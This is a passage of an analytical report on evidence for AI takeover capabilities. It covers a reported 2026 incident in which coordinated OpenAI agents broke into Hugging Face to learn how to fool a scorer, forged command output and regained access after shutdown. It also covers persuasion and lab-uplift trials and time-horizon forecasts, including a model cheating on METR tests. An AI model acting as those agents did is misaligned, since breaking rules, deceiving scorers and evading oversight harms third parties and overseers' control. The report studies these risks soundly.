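The ranges tested one agent at a time, so they did not measure coordination between agents. Coordination developed quickly on OpenAI's servers. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others took charge of parts of the attack. The agents developed ways to pause or veto work, and some began signing their messages cryptographically after a case of mistaken identity.

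Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own scores, because the results would help the others. In one case, an agent recruited for such an experiment hesitated because it had a large budget left, and other agents pressed it until it agreed. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

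The agents also made many mistakes. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another asked the others to leave its work alone, then found that one of them had changed it. Several made confident but wrong predictions about when their machines would restart. METR found it difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. A takeover by millions of copies would depend on good coordination, but these agents, nearly all copies of one model, misunderstood and obstructed each other much as people do.

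### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI and METR explain the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved as instructed, so a stolen solution wouldn't have helped them much.

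METR had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive seemed to be learning about the scorer for around 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. Both explanations have some support, but METR didn't have time to check the sorting in detail.

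The difference matters because fooling a scorer, unlike the ordinary cheating of copying an answer, means deceiving whoever is in charge of the test. An AI that planned a takeover would also have to deceive its overseers. But in the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool an automatic program, not a person.

The attack was also unnecessary. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct final answers without solving the tasks, and they could have passed by submitting those answers. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI hadn't included that check. Hundreds of agents showed impressive technical skill in carrying out a plan based on a false belief about their overseer, and a similar mistake could ruin a takeover plan.

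The agents understood that they were breaking the rules. One considered that the attack went beyond its task and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One agent refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher to ask for access to data. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

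This is much stronger evidence about propensity than the espionage campaign, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. It shows a strong tendency to break rules to complete a task, but doesn't suggest that the agents wanted power for its own sake. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as somewhat cautious. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

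### How much the faulty tests explain

The incident might never have happened if ExploitGym had contained only solvable tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't succeed as instructed kept looking for another way. The agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longest were the most likely to end up on the board.

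OpenAI had also turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. Its staff then missed several chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that models had been breaking out of their test environments before July. At the end of June, for example, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to agents using the internal service as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

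After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that its customers' agents normally use. In these preliminary experiments, the tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. The result is plausible, since models often behave differently under different instructions, though OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Some risk would still remain at this scale, because if the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have been left. That group might never have formed, though, since many agents joined because others were already taking part.

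The faulty tests explain only part of the tendency. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting around restrictions. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a good score. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. A company that fixed ExploitGym but kept rewarding such shortcuts could see the same behaviour in another setting.

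Other companies have had similar accidents. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used internally. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

A misconfigured test can also make propensity harder to judge. If a tester tells a model to attack a practice network but accidentally connects it to a real one, the model may believe that everything it can reach is part of the exercise. Such a mistake doesn't explain what OpenAI's agents did, because many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task.

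Broken tasks and missing safeguards explain why the agents attacked, but not how they had the skills to navigate the live systems of a company that had no part in the test. A criminal or a government with a similar model could simply order it to attack.

### Hiding, gathering resources and surviving discovery

An AI trying to take over would have to keep its access after breaking in, and the incidents provide much less evidence that it could do this. OpenAI's agents made little effort to hide from people. They wrote out their plans in their reasoning, and their messages stayed on the board for investigators to read. They often looked for ways past automatic security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid human attention.

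The agents did learn to falsify parts of the record. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, they had replaced the real output of a command with a fake one. Every case it found was a small and obvious test. METR can't rule out better forgeries, partly because it had to rely on AI to read most of the material. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack.

The agents nevertheless exchanged unauthorised messages for about two months before OpenAI understood how serious the problem was. This was mostly because staff misjudged the warnings, not because the agents hid well. An AI may therefore need little skill at hiding while its overseers aren't paying attention. Hiding from an organisation that is actively searching would be much harder, and no AI has shown it can do so for long.

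The agents also gathered few resources of their own. They used stolen credentials, and they used a storage account and another company's rented computing space as staging points, but the models ran on computers that OpenAI provided. To keep running after its developer tried to shut it down, an AI would have to copy itself to other computers and pay for them.

RepliBench, a benchmark AISI published in April 2025, divides self-replication into smaller skills, including getting money and computing power, copying the model's own files, and starting copies that keep running. AISI reports that success rates on tests of such skills rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but cautions that success on simplified tasks doesn't mean a model could replicate under real conditions. A full replication would need all of these skills in turn, so its success rate would probably be lower. These results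 are at grade 2 (shown in a component test).

Some evidence suggests that agents can recover after being discovered, but it is ambiguous. When OpenAI replaced the internal service on July 6, it erased the agents' messages and blocked the route they had used to take control. Within two days, agents found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. In both cases, though, OpenAI had started the new agents itself, so they didn't have to survive a shutdown or find a computer to run on.

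OpenAI's next response was more thorough. On July 20, it stopped the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

Hugging Face's defenders had already cut off the agents' access on July 13, and METR quotes three agents' reactions. One thought its credentials had expired, considered creating new ones and decided to wait. Another blamed an overloaded server and also decided to wait. The third posted on the message board that its credentials no longer worked. None of the three seems to have considered that someone had caught them. But the agents that had led the attack had stopped running more than a day earlier, for reasons METR couldn't determine, so Hugging Face never had to shut out the group at full strength.

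## Experiments with people on persuasion and laboratory biology

Researchers have to run experiments on people to measure properly whether an AI model can change someone's mind, or whether its advice would get a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. A program can't check either of these the way it can check whether a model has broken into a server. A second model can play the listener or the student, but real people may react differently.

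### How a randomised trial isolates uplift

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with AI help than without it. In a randomised trial, researchers measure uplift by deciding by lot who gets the AI. Apart from the AI, the two groups then differ only by chance, and the researchers can calculate how large a difference chance alone would plausibly produce. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't would be misleading, because the users may be keener or better trained to begin with. Researchers report uplift as a difference or a ratio. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% with it, the uplift is five percentage points, or twofold.

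The result also depends on what the comparison group is given. A would-be attacker can already search the web, so in a trial of dangerous skills the comparison group should have internet access. In persuasion trials, comparing the AI with a chat on a neutral topic shows whether it has any effect, and comparing it with a skilled person shows whether it can do anything a campaign couldn't already hire someone to do.

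### AI against debate champions and canvassers

Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and a program built for debating couldn't match professional debaters. Later chatbots seemed to equal or beat crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers this history and then tests newer models against experts. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The team registered its plans before collecting the data, which guards against choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards.

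In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that chatted about something non-political. Nobody learned whether their partner was a person. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards people rated the proposal again.

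The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was still more persuasive than the debaters, moving people by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. The table shows how the human groups compared.

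| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

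The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after each conversation. The eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

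### Why the AI won

The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all groups, those that made more claims persuaded people more.

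False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people were hardly any more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of its claims were false. This is worrying for public debate. But the AI was no more persuasive per word than a well-prepared debater, which doesn't suggest the superhuman insight into individual minds that some takeover stories give an AI.

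The AI's advantage may therefore depend on the medium. On the telephone, both sides must speak at roughly the same pace, so the AI might lose much of its lead. The experiments also stopped people from pasting in prepared text, as a real campaigner could. But much persuasion happens in writing, and one model can hold thousands of written conversations at once.

### Whether the effects last and survive resistance

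In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. For most of them, about ten months had passed. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

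One conversation with an AI had a small effect on opinions, and the team found no effect on giving. An AI could talk to the same person every day, but nobody knows whether the effects would add up or whether people would tire of it. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

The participants had also volunteered for a paid study and had little reason to be on guard. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). Earlier research has not found that labelling messages as coming from an AI makes them less persuasive, but a label is only a mild warning. Someone who has heard that an AI is trying to seize power would have a much stronger reason to distrust it.

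In each conversation, people heard only one side. Elections and public debates have at least two, and the other side may have an equally good AI. If both sides persuade equally well, their efforts could largely cancel out, and a large effect in an experiment might become a small one in an election. An AI seeking power would benefit more from persuasion that its opponents didn't notice, because they wouldn't respond to it.

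### From a donation to an accomplice

Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is easy, legal and pleasant, while an accomplice in a takeover would have to take serious risks, keep a secret and go on helping for months. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even votes and large donations may work differently from their £1 test, and helping with a crime is less like the test than either. Earlier work also found that an AI's effect on what people think can be unrelated to its effect on what they do.

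An AI wouldn't need to persuade the average person, however. It could approach millions and keep the few who agreed, but some of the others might report it. Suppose one person in 100,000 would knowingly join, and one in 1,000 would report the approach. The AI would then draw about a hundred reports for every recruit. It could lower that ratio by choosing its targets well, or by hiring people without telling them what the work is for.

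The few people who supervise an AI would be more useful to it than many strangers, because one engineer who grants an extra permission could matter more than a million changed opinions. The experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI could persuade its supervisors. A supervisor knows that the AI may be deceptive but may also have come to trust it after months of good work, while the people in the experiments spent 15 minutes with their persuader.

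Changing strangers' opinions by text is at maturity grade 3 (shown in a realistic simulation) because the people and the money were real, but the setting was a paid survey. Recruiting people to knowingly help with a dangerous plan is still at grade 1 (possible in principle).

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Written tests suggest that AI should be very helpful in biology. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than beginners with only the internet. But none of these tests measure the practical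 skill needed to handle equipment and living cells.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the advantage carries over to a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

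Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. The results mostly show that the tasks were too hard for nearly everyone.

Most specialists had expected a much larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for the AI group was 27%. Hong and colleagues had also planned the size of their trial around higher success rates. At the rates they got, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

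### What the 1.4-fold estimate allows and excludes

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is in that range.

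If 10% of beginners would complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 14% would complete it with AI, with an interval from about 7% to 26%. AI might therefore have lowered their success rate somewhat, made no difference or more than doubled it. The estimated probability that it helped at all is 85.5%. A fivefold or tenfold increase is very unlikely, at least for these people, tasks and models.

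A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not rule out an effect, and a doubling could matter a great deal if many people were trying. The combined estimate is less reliable than the main result because the team chose this analysis only after the trial. But there are other signs that AI helped somewhat. The people who had it got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and they succeeded at one of the tasks about six days sooner.

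The interval is for the average effect on beginners and doesn't apply to experts, who know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. It also applies only to the models of mid-2025, so a better model could have an effect well above 2.62 without contradicting the trial.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

One explanation for the result is that text can't teach manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If this explanation is right, smarter models may not help much until they can demonstrate techniques or control equipment. Scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI widely but get less help from it in the laboratory.

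Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer a different explanation, that the models often gave wrong advice. They reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with choices that a person could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, which suggests that the hands-on work was less of a barrier than it had seemed, although people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled in the laboratory.

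This explanation matters for forecasts because developers can correct bad advice by improving the model. Rodriguez and colleagues find that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial could find greater uplift. This is reasonable, but they are extrapolating from the quality of the advice to what beginners would achieve with it.

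### The shortage of newer trials

As of early November 2026, no team appears to have published a laboratory trial of models released that year. The newest study with human participants is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, the AI developer that made Beam, wanted to know whether releasing the model would add to the danger. Beginners had five hours to write a plan for dangerous laboratory work, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model gives beginners material help.

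That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The sample was small, and one participant's result was far from the rest. Comparing two models shows whether one is more dangerous than the other, but not how much either adds to what people can find with an internet search. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, though Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

The trial with 153 beginners cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. According to METR, developers released four new leading models in that time. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests are still informative. Trials with experts would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. But they are more relevant to the worst cases, because a skilled team is already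 closer to being able to make a weapon.

### Developers' thresholds

AI companies can't wait for such trials before releasing a model, so they set thresholds in advance and judge whether the model has reached them. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with novel ones. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* explains that a model reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

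In 2026 Anthropic judged that its strongest models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. *Section 2*, a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, says the model probably crossed CB-1 because it could give specific information that might save even experts substantial time. gentic.news reports the same judgment for Mythos 5, and an outside review by MCNAIR describes a finding that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) says the one for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards that block certain biology tasks.

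A company's judgment that a model has reached CB-1 does not show that anyone has made a weapon with its help. Anthropic has also reported possible misuse, and banned working scientists in five cases where their research could have supported biological weapons, though it couldn't say that they intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. These cases show that skilled people find the models useful for sensitive work, but they don't show how much the models helped, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without them.

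### How the same ability gets different verdicts

Developers also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how good that help is. Red-teaming, trials and precautionary decisions can lead to different conclusions about the same model because they measure different things and treat missing evidence differently.

| Method | What it measures or decides | Who uses the model | Result when evidence is unclear |
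|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | The average effect on success | Ordinary participants | No demonstrated uplift |
| Expert red-teaming | The quality of the best help available | Specialists who know what to ask | The specialists' judgment |
| Precaution | Whether the developer can rule out serious help | Anyone who might misuse it | Safeguards, as if the ability were present |

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) says that the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous uplift, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. That summer, the laboratory trial included models from the Opus 4 series and found no significant uplift. The two findings are compatible, because the trial couldn't reliably detect a 1.4-fold or even a 2.6-fold effect, and a cautious company wouldn't dismiss an effect of that size.

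Precaution makes sense when deciding on safeguards, because wrongly blocking legitimate research does much less harm than helping someone make a weapon. But a threshold applied as a precaution is poor evidence in a forecast. People who repeat "the company couldn't rule it out" easily turn it into "the model can do it".

The opposite error is also possible. gentic.news argues that thresholds for hard-to-measure abilities tend to be judged "not crossed" simply because nobody has produced the evidence. This is a fair criticism of the CB-2 verdict, since no company can ethically test whether its model would help to complete a new weapon. But Anthropic applied the safeguards for both thresholds to Mythos 5, so any such bias affected the label more than the precautions.

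### An AI that directs the work

These trials and thresholds are about people who use AI. The laboratory work could be easier in a takeover, where an AI would direct the people doing it. The beginners in the trial had to work out what to ask, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of what they were doing. An AI in charge could demand pictures and check every step. It might also need fewer people, since in one *ABC-Bench* experiment an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot and ran them successfully.

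The trial also left out much of what makes such a project hard. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and the participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. An AI would have to arrange all of this without attracting attention, and even then a pathogen might not give it control of anything. The AI could recruit trained biologists instead of unskilled people, but they would be much more likely to recognise what the work is for, and would then have to be willing to continue.

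## Forecasts that extend a measured trend

Tests and trials describe the models that existed at the time. To predict what later models will do, forecasters have to estimate how fast AI abilities are growing, and many take that estimate from a single chart. The chart, made by METR, plots the length of the tasks that AI models can complete against the models' release dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, called the underlying test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

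### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives skilled people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has a clear goal, and a program can check the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, who work as fast as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who completed it, because one very slow person affects the geometric mean less than they would affect an ordinary average. Each model gets six attempts at each task.

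Length here is a measure of difficulty. A model that completes a two-hour task usually does so several times faster than a person would.

METR fits a curve to each model's results, which has this general form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ *H*)^*β*).

The chance of success is exactly one half when the task length equals *H*, so *H* is the 50% time horizon. The exponent *β* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, METR at first measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a *β* of about 0.8 and a 23% chance of success at a ten-hour task. If the same curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take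 many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying without penalty would therefore help an attacker only on the tasks with mixed results.

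### From three minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
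| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The first five values come from METR (2026), which re-estimated its horizons in January with a larger set of 228 tasks, so GPT-5 has a longer horizon here than in the original measurement. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent values by up to about a fifth, so the 2025 rows are probably a little high.

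Figures for later models are less direct. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

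### Which doubling time to use

The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. In METR's January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 onwards, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Poleg reports that METR's fits with models up to April 2026 give doubling times of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. The most frequently quoted figure, about four months, is the middle estimate.

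Forecasters have good reason to give recent models more weight. Around 2024, developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, rewarding them for answers that a program could check. If this changed how quickly models improve, the older data come from a different process. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, but notes that these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes this kind of training easy.

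However, the fastest estimate comes from a short period and few models, and a burst of progress from a new training method may not last. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89, although METR had tested mostly the same models. Four months seems a reasonable central figure, with a plausible range of 89 to 196 days. Progress could be faster than this range implies if AI takes over more of the research, a shift that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports may have begun at Anthropic.

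Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. METR averages only the successful attempts, and some tasks have no successful human attempt. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. A bias that grows with task length would change the doubling time, for instance if METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't check for such a bias without more data from METR.

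### Seven doublings to a working year

Projecting the trend takes one formula:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*),

where *H*₀ is today's horizon, *D* the doubling time and *t* the time that has passed. The wait for any target is then *D* × log₂(target ÷ *H*₀). A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings. The table gives the wait in years for three doubling times, and repeats the calculation for both ends of the interval around Claude Mythos Preview's horizon.

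| Horizon in April 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 1.9 years | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 16 hours | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 55 hours | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

The central estimate is August 2028, and the dates in the table range from mid-2027 to mid-2030. Disagreement about the doubling time shifts the date more than uncertainty about the starting point does, even though estimates of the starting point span a factor of six. This is typical of exponential projections, since a factor of six is less than three doublings.

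These dates are for a 50% success rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, two doublings behind its 50% horizon. Reaching 2,000 hours at 80% would therefore take about eight months longer if both horizons keep growing at the same rate, as METR has found so far.

Larger projects don't fit on this scale because METR counts only work that people couldn't easily split up. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. Genewein and colleagues set their standard for superintelligence at ten years of work by tens of thousands of experts, which is at least 200 million hours. Counting doublings from 16 hours doesn't give a forecast for reaching that standard, because most of that work happens in parallel.

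### How the error grows with distance

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how wrong such projections tend to be in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They studied 53 technologies, such as solar panels, whose costs had fallen roughly exponentially. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a constant amount plus a random surprise. They tested the model by pretending to stand at a past date, making a forecast from the earlier data and comparing it with what happened. In the simplest version, where each year's surprise is independent of the last,

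typical error = *K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

*K* is the typical size of a yearly surprise, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of years of past data. The first term under the root comes from future surprises, which partly cancel out. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it becomes the larger term in long forecasts because the error from a wrong slope grows every year.

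Applying this to time horizons requires a guess at *K*. The horizon grew by about 2.1 doublings a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 3.6 doublings in the one year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. A typical surprise of one doubling a year is therefore plausible. With three years of data, the errors are as follows.

| Years ahead | Typical error in doublings | Horizon too high or too low by a factor of |
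|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 8 |
| 8 | 5.4 | 43 |

A forecast for 2030 could be off by a factor of eight and still predict when a given level will be reached to within about a year, because a quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

The table probably understates forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond found that surprises tend to persist, so a good year is more likely to follow another good year, which makes the errors larger. Their formula also assumes that future surprises will resemble past ones, so it can't account for a collapse in investment, a ban, or a new training method that no earlier data reflect. Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential growth the margins of uncertainty "rapidly explode", and that the average forecast may then be of little use for decisions.

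### Why an S-curve looks the same early on

Growth in a finite world eventually slows down. Genewein and colleagues expect that frictions, such as shortages of data or computing power, would bend even very fast growth into an S-shape, but they say that nobody knows when this would happen to AI. The simplest S-curve has a ceiling *C*:

*H*(*t*) = *C* ÷ (1 + (*C*/*H*₀ − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*D*)).

While the horizon is far below the ceiling, this is almost the same as the exponential formula. When the S-curve reaches 1% of the ceiling, it is 1% lower than the exponential it started on, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% lower. The next table compares an exponential with two S-curves. All three pass through 16 hours today and start out doubling every four months.

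| Date | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 20,000 hours | S-curve with a ceiling of 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 16 minutes |
| One year ago | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Today | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| In one year | 128 hours | 127 hours | 82 hours |
| In two years | 1,024 hours | 975 hours | 170 hours |

A trend that reaches a working year in 2028 and one that levels off at five working weeks differ by less than 10% in their past values. METR's intervals typically span a factor of four or more, so its data can't distinguish the two. METR gives this as a reason not to fit S-curves, since a small change in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. It also sees no sign of a slowdown yet. Both points are fair, but the lack of a visible slowdown is weak evidence that none is coming.

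The trend could also speed up. Someone who can manage a two-year project may need few new skills to manage a four-year one, and if the same is true of AI, later doublings would take less time than earlier ones. But METR found that a plain exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve with shortening doubling times.

### Where the measurement breaks down

METR has few tasks long enough to test the most capable models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to 50%, and the upper end of the interval rises sharply, as it did for Opus 4.6. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the set "nearly saturated". METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours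 are unreliable, so the projection to a working year starts at the limit of what the test can measure.

Cheating by models is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that its estimate of the model's time horizon depends heavily on how it treats such attempts.

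Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks of a certain length honestly, cheats on 20% and fails the other 40%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if those attempts are left out. The same results would therefore put the model's 50% horizon below, above or exactly at that task length, depending on how cheating is counted. Counting it as failure makes sense for an employer who wants working software, but less sense for someone worried about a takeover, because finding a way around the rules is one of the feared abilities.

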